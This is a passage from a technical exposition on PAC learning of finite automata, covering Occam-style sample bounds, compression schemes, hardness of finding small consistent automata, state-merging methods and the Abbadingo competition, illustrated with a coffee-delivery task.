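| 4√m | about 15,700 | about 15.4 million |

Removing the names of the states reduces the last figure to about 10 million. (Because the table's size includes a logarithm, the learner's output grows slightly faster than √m bits, but any β above 1/2 covers this.) The learner in the last row is an Occam algorithm if it is efficient, and its automaton is probably accurate on 95 percent of new traces. But that automaton may have 15,700 states for a task that needs four, so a person could hardly read the task's rules from it. Whether any efficient learner for automata compresses even this much is a separate computational question.

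### When the target's size is unknown

All these figures rely on knowing that the delivery task needs four states. A minimal learner can run without this information, because its output never has more states than the target, which limits its hypotheses to automata of at most that size. Its guarantee holds from 703 episodes if the target has four states, 1,867 if it has eight and 4,751 if it has sixteen, but a user who doesn't know the target's size can't tell which figure applies.

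The user can instead read a bound from the size of the learned automaton. Ngo (2011), in *Sample complexity for finite hypothesis classes*, solves the counting bound for the error: with probability at least 1−δ, every consistent hypothesis in H has an error of at most ln(|H|/δ)/m. A user who picks H after seeing the result breaks the rule that H must be fixed in advance. The remedy is to apply the bound to every size at once and divide δ among the sizes. Let H_s be the set of tables with s states, and give it the share δ/(s(s+1)). The shares are 1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on, and they add up to δ. With probability at least 1−δ, every consistent automaton with s states, for every s, then satisfies

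error ≤ ( ln|H_s| + ln( s(s+1)/δ ) ) / m.

For a three-state automaton, ln|H_3| is 18.56 and ln(12/0.01) is 7.09, which add up to 25.65. After 703 episodes, the error is at most 25.65/703, which rounds up to 0.037. The table gives the bound for other sizes, also rounded up.

| States in the learned automaton | Error bound after 703 episodes | Episodes for a bound of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.021 | 295 |
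| 3 | 0.037 | 513 |
| 4 | 0.055 | 762 |
| 5 | 0.074 | 1,035 |
| 8 | 0.139 | 1,953 |
| 16 | 0.346 | 4,863 |

Because the size is unknown, a four-state result now needs 762 episodes instead of 703. The bound for a three-state result does not depend on whether the target has three states, because the sum includes only the automata that the learner might return. *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira, 2026) explicitly states the theorem for a hypothesis class that may differ from the class of targets. If the target is the four-state delivery automaton and a three-state one fits all 703 traces, the three-state automaton is wrong, but its error is still probably below 0.037.

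A user may also want to keep collecting episodes until the bound falls to 0.05. Each look at the data is another chance to accept a bad automaton, so the user must divide δ among the looks too. If the j-th look gets a fraction 1/(j(j+1)) of δ, reaching the bound at the third look takes about 50 more episodes than with a single planned look.

### Descriptions that may use the target

The drawback of counting bits is that the count depends on how the automaton is encoded. If a programmer stores each state name in eight bits instead of two, the delivery table takes 164 bits, and a bound based on length rises from 703 episodes to 2,366, even though the automata are the same.

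Li and colleagues avoid this by using *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest program that outputs a given string. The unused bits in a wasteful format do not count, because a short program can fill them in. Li and colleagues also let the program read the target. In their definition, an Occam algorithm outputs a consistent hypothesis whose complexity, given the target, is less than m/f(m), where f is a compression factor that increases with m. Their theorem says that the number of examples

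m = max{ (2/ε)·ln(2/δ), the smallest m with f(m) ≥ 2 ln 2/ε }

is then enough. For ε = 0.05 the compression factor has to reach 27.7. The proof is again a union bound, this time over the hypotheses with such short programs, of which there are fewer than 2^(m/f(m)).

A description of the learner's output can refer to the target, even though the learner does not know the target, because the guarantee concerns one fixed target at a time. The union bound for each target only has to cover the hypotheses that the learner might output for that target.

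Learning a conjunction, such as "x₁ and not x₄", shows how many examples this can save. The standard algorithm starts with every variable and its negation, then deletes whatever a positive example contradicts. It never deletes a part of the target. If the target mentions 15 of 20 variables, those 15 must be in the output once the learner has seen a positive example. Each of the other five can appear plain, appear negated or be absent, which leaves 3^5 = 243 possible outputs instead of 3^20, or about 3.5 billion. At the usual ε and δ, the number of examples needed falls from about 530 to about 200. Li and colleagues use this kind of analysis to correct a common belief that Haussler's more sophisticated greedy algorithm always needs fewer examples. Haussler's algorithm does better when the target is short, but the standard algorithm often does better otherwise.

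Applying the sharper theorem to automata requires some knowledge of how the learner's output relates to the target. If someone could prove that a learner's four-state table always differs from the delivery table in at most two of the 20 transitions, there would be 1,771 possible outputs, and 242 episodes would be enough. Without such a proof, the sharper theorem helps little for a table this small. Kolmogorov complexity is uncomputable in general, and its value depends on the programming language up to a constant, which can easily exceed 44 bits. Li and colleagues regard the length-based version as a computable approximation to theirs. For the delivery task, counting the machines directly is more useful.

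### Keeping traces instead of bits

A learner can also compress a sample by discarding most of it. In a *sample compression scheme*, the learner keeps at most k of its m examples, and a fixed rule rebuilds from them a hypothesis that is consistent with all m. For automata, the rule might be to take the first automaton on a fixed list that fits the retained traces. Goldberg and colleagues present the proof, due to Nick Littlestone and Manfred Warmuth, that this also leads to good predictions. For any particular choice of k traces, the rebuilt automaton does not depend on the other m−k, so those serve as an independent test. A union bound over all choices of at most k traces gives

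Pr[ error > ε ] ≤ Σ C(m, i)·e^(−ε(m−i)), summed over i from 0 to k,

where C(m, i) is the number of ways to choose i traces out of m. If a delivery learner could always manage with five retained traces, 649 episodes would be enough. The number of states does not appear in this calculation, so the rebuilt automaton could be large.

Learnability and this kind of compression imply each other. Shay Moran and Amir Yehudayoff proved in 2016 that every class of VC dimension d has a scheme whose size is at most exponential in d. *Near-Quadratic Sample Compression for All VC Classes* (2026) lowers this bound to roughly d². The delivery class has dimension at most 41, and for d = 41 the bound falls from 2.2 trillion to about 1,700, ignoring constants and logarithms. Whether a constant multiple of d is always enough remains open. These results do not bound the time needed to compute the compression.

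### From learning back to compression

The Occam theorem shows that efficient compression into a short hypothesis is sufficient for efficient learning. In 1989 Blumer and colleagues listed the converse as an open problem, asking whether the ability to learn a class efficiently implies the ability to find short consistent hypotheses. The question is difficult because a PAC learner may make mistakes on its own sample, which an Occam algorithm is not allowed to do.

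Board and Pitt (1992), in *On the necessity of Occam algorithms*, proved the converse for classes that are *closed under exception lists*. In such a class, given any hypothesis and any finite list of examples, one can efficiently build another hypothesis in the class that disagrees with the original on exactly those examples. These classes are PAC learnable if and only if they have an Occam algorithm, which may be randomised.

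Automata over a fixed set of events have this property. Exceptions can be added to an automaton by placing a prefix tree of the exceptional sequences in front of it. The new automaton starts at the root of the tree and follows its branches as long as the events match the start of an exception. When they stop matching, it continues from the state that the original automaton would have reached. The outputs in the tree are the same as the original automaton's unless an exception changes them.

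For example, the three-state automaton with no coffee rule wrongly outputs "done" after the sequence mail, office. Adding three states, one each for the empty sequence, mail, and mail followed by office, corrects this trace and gives a six-state automaton. But the new automaton still outputs "done" after the sequence nothing, mail, office. Adding exceptions corrects the recorded traces without encoding the rule, and each exception of length n adds at most n+1 states.

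Board and Pitt's proof runs the PAC learner on the sample itself. Whenever the learner asks for a random example, it receives one drawn uniformly from the m examples already collected. If its hypothesis has an error of at most ε under this distribution, it is wrong on at most εm examples, and an exception list corrects them. The remaining task is to choose ε so that the final hypothesis is short. A smaller ε leaves fewer exceptions, but it gives the learner more time and so allows it to output a longer hypothesis. Suppose the running time grows as (1/ε)^k. A program can't output more than it has time to write, so the hypothesis has at most this order of size. With

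ε = m^(−1/(k+1)),

the size of the hypothesis and the number of exceptions both grow as m^(k/(k+1)), which is a power below 1. For k = 1 and 10,000 examples, ε is 0.01 and there are at most 100 exceptions. For k = 3, ε is 0.1 and there may be 1,000.

This proves that an Occam algorithm exists, but the constructed algorithm uses data inefficiently. When hypothesis complexity is measured by VC dimension, the exponent β is 1 − 1/(k+1)², so the exponent 1/(1−β) in the Occam theorem becomes (k+1)². For k = 3, converting a learner into an Occam algorithm and then applying the theorem gives a sample bound that contains a sixteenth power.

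The 1992 proof also left a gap, which *On the equivalence of Occam algorithms* (Keinath-Esmail, 2023, revised 2025) closed. Board and Pitt's algorithm receives the target's size s and the failure probability δ as inputs, and its output may get longer as δ gets smaller. The algorithm in Blumer and colleagues' definition receives only the sample, and the limit on its output's length does not depend on δ. Later work had relied on the equivalence without checking that the two definitions match. Keinath-Esmail's construction replaces both inputs with a single number y, using y as the assumed size and 1/y as the failure probability. The algorithm picks y about as large as the number of examples allows. Once the sample is large enough, y exceeds both s and 1/δ, and the original argument holds with a length limit that does not depend on δ.

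Keinath-Esmail also notes that, without the exception list, the output of any efficient PAC learner run on the sample in the same way is already short and agrees with all but a fraction ε of the examples. Every efficient PAC learner therefore compresses its data approximately. The class needs to be closed under exceptions only if the hypothesis must agree with every example.

Li and colleagues also achieve consistency another way, by running the learner three times on the sample with ε = 1/(2√m). The second run gives so much weight to the first hypothesis's mistakes that the second hypothesis has to get all of them right. The third run uses only the examples that one of the first two hypotheses got wrong. At most one of the three hypotheses is then wrong on any example, so their majority vote is correct on the whole sample. This works for any class that can express such a vote compactly,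 including threshold circuits, which Li and colleagues say are not closed under exceptions in their representation. Automata can also express the vote by running three machines side by side, so three four-state automata combine into one with at most 64 states.

The original theorem can also be used to prove impossibility, because a class with no efficient PAC learner has no Occam algorithm. *Fitting and Learning Basis-Restricted Propositional Formulas* (2026) applies this to logical formulas built from a limited set of connectives. Occam algorithms exist for formulas that use only "and", only "or", only "not" or only "exclusive or", with or without the constants true and false. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, none exists for any other choice of connectives. For automata over a fixed set of events, the theorem and Board and Pitt's converse together show that an efficient learner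 that outputs automata exists exactly when an efficient Occam algorithm does, so evidence that either problem is computationally hard also applies to the other.

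## Finding a small consistent automaton: what can be computed

The sample bounds assume that the learner has found its automaton, however long the search takes. For the delivery task, the search is easy. There are 2^44 tables, but a program can try only a small fraction of them by filling in an entry only when a trace first uses it and backing up at the first wrong label. Even a program that tries every table takes time proportional to the amount of data if the numbers of states and events are fixed. But the number of tables grows quickly with the numbers of states and events, and with eight states and five events there are already 2^128. Hardness results apply to methods that must handle automata of every size in time polynomial in the length of the sample.

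### The exact minimum

Mark Gold proved in 1978 that finding a smallest consistent automaton is NP-hard. Dumitru, Yoshinaka and Shinohara (2026), in *Learning deterministic finite-state machines from the prefixes of a single string*, review a short later proof by Chenyi Zhang. Zhang's proof reduces from graph colouring, the NP-complete problem of deciding whether K colours are enough to colour a graph's vertices so that no edge joins two vertices of the same colour.

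Every vertex and every edge of the graph becomes an event, and each episode consists of a vertex followed by one of its edges. The output after the vertex is always "reject". The output after the edge is "accept" if the episode began at the edge's lower-numbered end and "reject" otherwise. Two vertices joined by an edge must lead to different states, because that edge has to produce a different output after each of them. (The event office required two different states for the same reason in the two-trace delivery sample.) Vertices with no edge between them may share a state. The states that follow the first event act as colours, and the output "accept" needs one more state. A consistent automaton with K+1 states exists exactly when K colours are enough to colour the graph. A triangle needs three colours, so its sample needs four states.

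Finding a consistent automaton can be hard even when it has few states. Pitt and Warmuth report in *The Minimum Consistent DFA Problem Cannot be Approximated within any Polynomial* (1993) that Dana Angluin showed it is NP-hard to decide whether a consistent automaton with two states exists. This result requires the number of events to vary. Five events allow only 4,096 two-state tables, few enough to check one by one, while the 256 inputs of the original office grid allow 2^514.

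Complete data make the problem easier. Boris Trakhtenbrot and Yakov Barzdin gave a polynomial-time method for samples that contain every sequence up to some length. Angluin showed in 1978 that the problem becomes NP-hard again if even a small fixed fraction of the sequences is missing. With five events, a complete sample up to length seven has 97,656 sequences, and an agent that collects random episodes will hardly ever collect them all.

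### Any polynomial of the minimum

Gold's result does not rule out an Occam algorithm, because such an algorithm may return an automaton with more states than the minimum. In 1988 Ming Li and Umesh Vazirani showed that, unless P = NP, no efficient method can guarantee fewer than 9/8 times the minimum number of states. Pitt and Warmuth then ruled out much weaker guarantees. If the smallest consistent automaton has opt states, then for every constant k, no polynomial-time method can always return a consistent automaton with fewer than opt^k states, unless P = NP. This holds even with only two events, and even if the method may return a nondeterministic automaton or a regular expression.

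The proof starts from the NP-complete problem 1-in-3-SAT. An instance consists of variables and groups of three variables, and a solution makes each variable true or false so that every group contains exactly one true variable. In the simplest version of the proof, each variable is an event. Every setting of the variables defines a *modular counter*, an automaton with a prime number p of states arranged in a ring. A true variable moves the counter one state forward, and a false variable leaves it in place. The counter accepts only in its start state, so it accepts a word exactly when the number of true variables in the word is a multiple of p.

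Negative examples exclude the counters of wrong settings. For a group with the variables a, b and c, one such example is a word that contains a once, b p−1 times and c once. If exactly one of the three variables is true, the counter moves 1 or p−1 steps and rejects the word. If a and b are true and c is false, it moves p steps, returns to the start and accepts. Labelling the word "reject" therefore rules out that setting and keeps every correct one. Other words rule out the other wrong settings.

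The learner may return an automaton that is not a counter, so the sample must also constrain all other small automata. The 1989 conference version does this with a single positive example, a long word repeated p^k times. An automaton with fewer than p^k states must revisit a state while reading the repetitions, so it contains a loop. Each string that leads around the loop gives a linear equation that sets the number of true variables in the string to zero modulo p. The negative examples are chosen so that the automaton would accept one of them if these equations had no solution in common with the puzzle. A consistent automaton with fewer than p^k states can therefore exist only if the puzzle has a solution.

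If the puzzle has a solution, a counter with p states fits the sample. If it has none, every consistent automaton has at least p^k states. For k = 2, the proof needs p to be a prime above 128, such as 131. The minimum number of states, opt, is then either 131 or at least 17,161. If a learner always output an automaton with fewer than opt² states, the size of that automaton would show whether the puzzle has a solution.

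### Why this does not settle PAC learning

Pitt and Warmuth's theorem rules out a general method that guarantees at most opt^k states. The Occam condition is weaker because it also allows a factor m^β that grows with the sample, so the theorem does not rule out PAC learning of automata. Among the delivery learners considered earlier, one returned at most 16 states, the square of the target's four, and another returned up to 4√m. The theorem applies to the first kind of guarantee but not the second. On a long sample, 4√m can be far larger than any fixed power of opt, while the automaton still compresses the data enough to predict well.

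If P ≠ NP, Corollary 6.2 of the conference version rules out some guarantees that grow with the sample. Let N be the total number of letters in all the examples, which Pitt and Warmuth use in place of m when the examples are not too long. Then no polynomial-time method can always find a consistent automaton with at most opt^α · N^β states for the following values of α and β.

| Power of the minimum, α | Excluded powers of the sample length, β |
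|---|---|
| any α ≥ 0 | β = 0 |
| α = 1 | β < 1/14 |
| α = 1.5 | β < 1/28 |

More generally, for α between 1 and 2 the corollary excludes every β below (2−α)/14. An Occam algorithm may have any α and any β below 1, so most of the range stays open. The 14 comes from a separate proof for k = 2, in which the sample length N is roughly p^14 when p is large. N^(1/14) is then about p, so a learner limited to opt · N^(1/14) states may return about p² states whether or not the puzzle has a solution, and the size of its output no longer shows whether one exists.

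Pitt and Warmuth also remark that their counters are easy to predict, which follows from linear algebra. Suppose a learner is given p and records, for each accepted word, how often each variable occurs in it, modulo p. If the counts of a new word are a linear combination of counts already recorded, the counter must accept the new word too. The learner predicts "accept" for such words and "reject" for all others. It makes a mistake only when the counts of an accepted word are not such a combination. Each mistake adds a dimension to the span of the recorded counts, so with n variables there are at most n mistakes. The hard part for these targets is expressing the predictions as a small automaton.

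*Pre-Reduction Graph Products* (Chalermsook, Laekhanukit and Nanongkai, 2014) closed the gap after 25 years. It proved that for samples of size N and any small constant ε (unrelated to the error tolerance), it is NP-hard to tell whether the smallest consistent automaton has at most N^ε states or at least N^(1−ε). A prefix tree never has many more than N states, so in the worst case no efficient method does much better than storing the sample.

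This is enough to exclude every Occam algorithm for automata. Suppose one returned an automaton with at most s²·√N states for a target with s states. With ε = 0.1, if an automaton with N^0.1 states fits the sample, the algorithm returns one with at most N^0.7 states. If the smallest consistent automaton has N^0.9 states, the algorithm must return one with at least N^0.9. The size of the output would therefore distinguish the two cases, which is NP-hard. The same calculation works for every β below 1 and every power of s if ε is small enough.

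Their proof also uses graph colouring. It first multiplies a graph by itself several times, which makes a gap in the number of colours very large, and then turns the product into strings. A compact encoding keeps the number of strings close to the number of vertices in the product. The strings are short, with length proportional to log N, so the difficulty does not depend on long episodes.

Since Board and Pitt had shown that a PAC learner for automata implies a randomised Occam algorithm, automata have no efficient PAC learner that outputs automata unless NP = RP. RP is the class of problems that fast randomised algorithms can solve with errors on one side only. Chalermsook and colleagues note that NP ≠ RP is the weakest assumption under which one could hope to prove this.

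### Prediction in any form

A learner that only has to predict need not output an automaton, and this freedom sometimes makes a hard problem easy. Kearns and Valiant, in *Cryptographic Limitations on Learning Boolean Formulae and Finite Automata* (1994), mention formulas that join two conjunctions with "or". Learning them is NP-hard if the hypothesis must have the same form, but can be done in polynomial time if the hypothesis may take a different form.

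The freedom does not help for automata if some standard cryptographic problems are hard. In public-key cryptography, Alice publishes a function f that anyone can compute but only she can invert, and Bob sends her f(x) instead of the message x. An eavesdropper, Eve, can encrypt as many messages of her own as she likes, and each pair of f(x) and x is a labelled example of the inverse function. If she could learn the inverse efficiently from these examples, she could read Bob's messages. In a secure system, therefore, the inverse cannot be learned efficiently, even though it has a short description, which Alice uses to decode.

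Kearns and Valiant found that finite automata, even those without loops, are among the simplest classes that still contain such functions. An efficient learner for automata could be used to break the RSA cryptosystem and to factor Blum integers, which are products of two primes that each leave remainder 3 on division by 4. This is true even if the learner predicts only slightly better than guessing, and whatever kind of program it uses to predict. So if these two problems are hard, learning a neural network instead of an automaton would not give an efficient learner for all small automata either.

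Kearns and Valiant reach a stronger conclusion than Chalermsook and colleagues, but they also make a stronger assumption, and an efficient factoring algorithm would invalidate their argument even if P ≠ NP. There is evidence that this assumption is hard to weaken. Applebaum, Barak and Xiao showed in 2008 that many standard kinds of reduction cannot derive the hardness of prediction with hypotheses of any form from NP-hardness alone, unless the polynomial hierarchy, a sequence of complexity classes extending NP, collapses.

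### Outcomes after every event

Most of these proofs use one label per string, whereas an agent in the delivery task gets an outcome after every event. Dumitru and colleagues proved that this extra information does not make the search easier in the worst case. Given several runs with two possible events and two possible outputs at each step, no polynomial-time method can always find a consistent automaton whose size is bounded by a polynomial in the minimum size, unless P = NP.

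The proof adapts Zhang's colouring argument to two events, 0 and 1. Each string has a code for a vertex, then a long block of L zeros, then a code for an edge. The output changes only at the end of the block, so the automaton needs L separate states to count the zeros. Vertices of the same colour can share these states, but neighbouring vertices need separate ones. Since the blocks take up almost all the states, the graph can be coloured with K colours exactly when some consistent automaton has fewer than (K+1)·L states.

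They also showed that finding the minimum is still NP-complete when the sample is one sequence with an output after each event, the case closest to a single long run of an agent that never resets its environment. The construction joins the strings from the first proof into one and puts an even longer block of zeros before each. An automaton within the size limit has too few states for two separate chains for these longer blocks, so it has to return to the same state after each one, which acts as a reset. Whether an efficient method can approximate the minimum from a single run remains open. The long blocks account for most of the automaton's states, so this proof does not rule out even an efficient method that always finds an automaton at most twice the minimum size.

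### Random automata

Hardness proofs rely on automata and samples designed to be difficult, and a typical automaton may be easier to learn. Researchers have studied this possibility by choosing the transition table, the input sequences, or both at random.

One approach restricts the learner to *statistical queries*. The learner asks for the average of some function over the examples, without seeing them individually, and receives an answer correct to within a chosen tolerance. Many noise-tolerant methods work this way. Giapitzakis, Fountoulakis and colleagues (2025), in *On the Statistical Query Complexity of Learning Semiautomata*, proved a hardness result for such learners when the input words are uniformly random. A *semiautomaton* is a transition table without accepting states, and the learner must predict the final state from the word and the start state.

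The construction uses N! semiautomata with N states. Each letter has an assigned pair of states, and a coin flip decides for each semiautomaton whether the letter swaps the pair or does nothing. After T random letters, the probability that two of these semiautomata reach the same state is within (1 − 1/(2N))^T of 1/N, the rate expected by chance. For 20 states, the difference from chance falls below 1/20! after about 1,670 letters. The averages the learner gets from its queries then contain almost no information about which semiautomaton produced the data, so the learner needs either more than polynomially many queries or more than polynomial precision.

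The result requires an alphabet that grows like N³·ln N, which is about 24,000 letters for 20 states, ignoring constant factors, so it does not apply to a task with five events. Hardness for statistical queries also does not imply hardness for every method. Giapitzakis and colleagues recall that computing the parity of a hidden subset of bits is hard for statistical-query learners. But a learner that sees individual, correctly labelled examples can find the subset by solving linear equations, much as it can predict Pitt and Warmuth's counters.

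*Polynomial-Time Learning of Random Automata from One Label per Word* (Cheng, 2026) gives an efficient learner for random automata with n states and two letters. It assumes that each of the 2n transitions leads to a uniformly random state and that all training words are uniformly random and of equal length. For any fixed β, it gives a polynomial-time method that works on all transition tables except a fraction that shrinks faster than n^(−β). On every table outside that fraction, the method works for every start state and every choice of accepting states.

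Each training word has only one label, at the end. To reconstruct the states, the learner needs to compare two continuations from the same hidden state, and no single word contains both. Cheng's method uses pairs of runs that start in independent random states and read the same letters. Once two runs reach the same state, they stay together. With each further letter, about one in n of the pairs that are still apart will merge. By comparing averages for histories of two consecutive lengths, the learner can cancel the contribution of the separate pairs. This leaves the contribution of the merged pairs, in which both continuations start from the same state.

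The method is polynomial in theory but impractical. In a basic version, for words of length n and random accepting states, the first batch of examples grows as n^573722, ignoring logarithmic factors. For n = 4, n^573722 has about 345,000 digits. Cheng also tested the step that reconstructs the states, using exact averages computed from the hidden tables instead of estimates from data. With histories of at least 20 letters, the step recovered 58 of 61 automata with 6, 10 or 16 states. In the other three, some pairs of states never merge.

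The theorem guarantees predictions on new words of the same length and distribution, but not recovery of the target's table. It also doesn't cover the delivery task, which has five events and a table very unlike a random one. The states *done* and *failed* are both traps. If all five events are equally likely at each step, a quarter of all runs eventually end in *done* and three quarters in *failed*, so the learner gains no information from most later events.

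Other learners avoid the difficulty by getting more information. In a 1997 paper by Yoav Freund and colleagues, the learner sees a label at every step of a random walk. *Learning to Reason with Curriculum II* (Rajaraman, Huang and colleagues, 2026) lets the learner ask for hidden states. It also assumes a subroutine that finds a transition function consistent with the answers, so it does not address how to compute one.

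### Exact search with a satisfiability solver

People can find minimal automata for samples of moderate size, even though the problem is hard in the worst case. A common method is to fix a number of states n, write a logical formula that can be satisfied exactly when a consistent automaton with n states exists, and give it to a satisfiability solver, a program that searches for values that make a formula true.

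The formula starts from the prefix tree of the sample. For each state of the tree and each state of the automaton, a variable indicates whether the first maps to the second. Other variables describe the automaton's table and outputs. The formula requires every tree state to map to exactly one automaton state, every recorded output to match, and every step in the tree to follow the table. For example, if two tree states map to the same automaton state, their successors on the event coffee must also map to the same automaton state.

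With 703 delivery traces, each 20 events long and with all event types equally likely, the tree has about 11,700 states. For n = 4, this gives about 46,800 mapping variables, plus 80 for the transitions and 4 for the outputs. The search begins at n = 1 and adds a state each time the solver proves that no consistent automaton with n states exists, so the first n that works is the minimum.

Unless the formula fixes the names of the states, the solver may repeat the same failed search under different names. With 64 states, there are 63! ways to name all but the start state. Programmers therefore add conditions that force a standard numbering, but the running time can still grow exponentially with the size of the problem.

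### State merging

For larger problems, most practical methods start with the prefix tree and merge pairs of states as long as no conflict arises. Merging two states can force further merges, because their successors under the same event must be merged too. The learner rejects a merge if it, or any merge it forces, would join a "done" state to a "not done" state.

The two delivery traces show how merging works and how it can produce the wrong automaton. The first trace (nothing, coffee, nothing, nothing, office) ends in "done", and the second (coffee, decoration, office) does not. Their tree has nine states. The learner can merge the start with the state after the first "nothing", which forces it to merge the two states after "coffee" as well. It can then merge these with the next two states in the first trace, because "nothing" changes no output there. This leaves five states. The sample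 also allows the learner to merge the start with both the state after the broken decoration and the state after that. The result is the three-state automaton for the milder task, in which a decoration only spills the coffee. A third trace (coffee, decoration, coffee, office), with the output "not done" throughout, would have prevented the learner from merging the start with the state after the broken decoration.

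A larger sample offers many possible merges, and their order matters because a simple state-merging learner never undoes one. A wrong merge early on can block correct ones later and leave the learner with a consistent automaton that has far more states than necessary. *Evidence-driven* state merging reduces this risk by counting how many labels agree in the two parts of the tree that each possible merge would combine, and making the merge with the highest count first. *Learning DFAs by Evolving Short Sequences of Merges* (2021) reports experiments on thousands of problems to determine when state merging succeeds, and proposes an evolutionary search over short sequences of merges as an alternative.

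Some state-merging methods provably find the smallest automaton if the sample contains certain informative strings, but these depend on the target, and a random sample may not contain them. Soubki and Heinz (2023) found that state-merging methods did worse on a benchmark of formal languages than such theorems would suggest. State merging has no Occam guarantee. If NP ≠ RP, Chalermsook and colleagues' theorem implies that no change to how merges are scored can provide one for all targets while keeping the method efficient.

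The error bound based on the size of the learned automaton still applies, but it is of little use if state merging returns too many states. Testing the automaton on fresh episodes then takes less data. An automaton with an error above 0.05 has less than a 1 percent chance of labeling 90 fresh episodes without a mistake, so the user can accept an automaton of any size that labels all 90 correctly. If it fails and the user tries another, δ has to be divided among the attempts.

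### The Abbadingo competition

The best-known test of these methods is Abbadingo One, a competition that Kevin Lang and Barak Pearlmutter opened in March 1997. It tested average-case learning from given training data, using random strings and random target automata over two letters. The targets had nominal sizes from 64 to 512 states, and some of the twelve challenge problems had much sparser data than others. To solve a problem, an entrant had to label at least 99 percent of a set of test strings correctly.

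Entrants solved the first problem within three days and eventually solved nine of the twelve. Lang, Pearlmutter and Price (1998), in *Results of the Abbadingo One DFA Learning Competition*, explain that the organisers wanted to encourage methods that scale to larger automata and to sparser data. Two algorithms won. Rodney Price's introduced the idea of ordering merges by the evidence in their favour.

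The competition's sample sizes are far below the counting bound. For 64 states and two letters, the natural logarithm of the number of tables after renaming is about 375.7. With an error of 0.01 and δ = 0.01, the formula gives

(375.7 + 4.6) / 0.01 ≈ 38,000 strings.

The three problems with targets of about 64 states came with 1,521 to 3,478 strings. The table shows what the counting bound guarantees for a consistent 64-state automaton at each sample size, again with δ = 0.01.

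| Training strings | Share of the 38,000 | Guaranteed error at most |
|---|---|---|
| 3,478 | 9% | 11.0% |
| 2,499 | 7% | 15.3% |
| 1,521 | 4% | 25.1% |

Entrants reached an error of at most 1 percent with about a tenth of the data the bound requires, or less. This does not contradict the bound, because the bound covers every target and every distribution. It allows for wrong automata with an error just above 1 percent, which a random string eliminates only about once in a hundred draws. When the target and the strings are both random, a wrong automaton usually disagrees with the target on a large share of the strings, so each label eliminates many more candidates.

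No method can identify a typical 64-state target from fewer than roughly 540 strings, because specifying one of these machines takes about 542 bits and each string provides at most one. The smallest of the three samples is less than three times that size.

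## Does the theorem favour simple automata, or only few of them?

The Abbadingo organisers chose the size of their target automata. Someone who infers an automaton for a real task doesn't know the target's size, and usually prefers a small automaton because of Occam's razor. Blumer and colleagues encouraged this in their 1987 paper, where they wrote that the razor produces hypotheses that "with high probability will be predictive of future observations". Kearns and Vazirani call the theorem a formal justification of the Occam principle in a restricted setting. We can check whether it is by looking at what the proof uses.

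### What the proof assumes

For the delivery task, the counting argument has four premises.

1. The designer fixes a list of automata before collecting any traces.
2. The list has at most 2^44 members.
3. The 703 traces are independent draws from the distribution on which error is measured, and the target labels them.
4. Some automaton on the list agrees with all 703 traces.

By the theorem, with probability at least 0.99 over the draw of the traces, every automaton on the list that agrees with them has an error of at most 0.05. The theorem's premises don't involve the number of states. The designer uses that number only as a way to choose a list, and the automata with at most four states make a list of the right length.

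Sterkenburg (2023) recounts in *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* that in 1978, nine years before the theorem, Judea Pearl connected the simplicity of a hypothesis with its credibility by noting that a language has few short sentences. Pearl added that any other set with the same number of hypotheses would have given identical results.

### Large automata with the same bound

Suppose a designer generates 2^44 automata with 1,000 states each, filling in every table at random before seeing any data. Each table takes about 51,000 bits instead of 44. The list still has at most 2^44 automata, so the union bound gives the same figure. If one of these automata agrees with 703 traces, the same guarantee applies to it as to a four-state automaton.

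Cosma Shalizi (2010), in *"Occam"-style Bounds for Long Programs*, gives a version with computer programs. Number all classification rules in some fixed order. For a sample of n examples, keep only the rules whose serial number is m^(m^m), where m is a prime no larger than n. For m = 5 the serial number already has 2,185 digits, and for m = 7 it has almost 696,000, so most of these rules are enormously long programs. But there are only about n/ln n of them. The probability that any rule with an error above q fits all n examples is therefore at most about

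n · (1−q)^n / ln n,

which tends to zero for every q above zero. With the usual ε and δ, 161 examples are enough. The primes play no special part, and Shalizi notes that a random set of rules with the same density would do as well.

Large automata can even need fewer episodes than small ones. Suppose the designer knows that a task is done once the agent has met a particular event a certain number of times, but doesn't know the event or the number, which is at most 1,000. There are 5,000 such automata, and the largest has 1,001 states. The formula gives 263 episodes, compared with 703 for the four-state class.

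### Why a random list is useless

The list of random automata satisfies the first three premises and almost certainly fails the fourth. Suppose the first four traces, of 20 events each, include a delivery. They take a typical 1,000-state automaton through more than 70 different states, and each of those states must have the output in the record. The outputs are coin flips, so a typical automaton passes with probability below 2^−70. The chance that any of the 2^44 automata passes is less than one in a million, and 699 traces remain. The guarantee for this list is therefore correct but almost certainly applies to no automaton.

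The four-state list does better only if the target is on it. Pedro Domingos objected in 1999, in a passage that Sterkenburg quotes, that such results apply when a designer picks a small set in advance and finds "by good fortune" that a member fits the data. They give no guidance on which set to pick. Choosing automata by their number of states assumes that real tasks need few states, which the theorem does not establish.

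No theorem could justify favouring simple automata without assumptions about the tasks. If every way of labelling the unseen sequences were equally likely, half of the possible targets would accept any given new sequence and half would reject it. A four-state automaton, like any other predictor, would then do no better than chance. This is the idea behind the *no-free-lunch* theorems of machine learning. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026), which discusses the razor in science more widely, finds no serious foundation for the belief that simpler hypotheses are more likely to be true.

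### Why the list has to come first

The first premise is easy to violate without noticing. Suppose a designer collects 703 traces with all five events equally likely, stores them in a lookup table of about 11,700 states, and then declares this one automaton to be the whole hypothesis class. With |H| = 1, the formula gives a bound of only 93 episodes. Yet the table is wrong on about a quarter of new traces. Whenever the agent delivers the coffee, the new trace eventually differs from every recorded one, and from then on the table outputs "not done".

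The proof's first step does not hold for the lookup table. If an automaton with an error above 0.05 is chosen before the traces are drawn, the probability that it agrees with all 703 of them is below 10^−15. But the lookup table is certain to agree, because the designer built it from those traces.

Malcolm Forster and Elliott Sober raised a similar puzzle about curve fitting in 1994. If a family with a single, perfectly fitting curve counts as maximally simple, the advice to trade fit for simplicity seems empty. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor*, a sequel to the 2023 paper, replies that the guarantees concern choices made before sampling. Before the traces exist, nobody has reason to put that particular curve or lookup table on the list.

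Milder versions of the mistake are more likely in practice. A designer might notice from the traces that the agent never seems to lose its coffee, and then adopt the class of 1,125 restricted cascades. The earlier figure of 233 episodes for that class then no longer holds. If the designer could have chosen any of 1,000 restrictions of this size, depending on the traces, the list has to include the members of all of them, and the requirement rises to 371 episodes. Alternatively, the designer can choose the class from one batch of traces and count only the episodes collected afterwards.

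### Herrmann's Anti-Occam theorem

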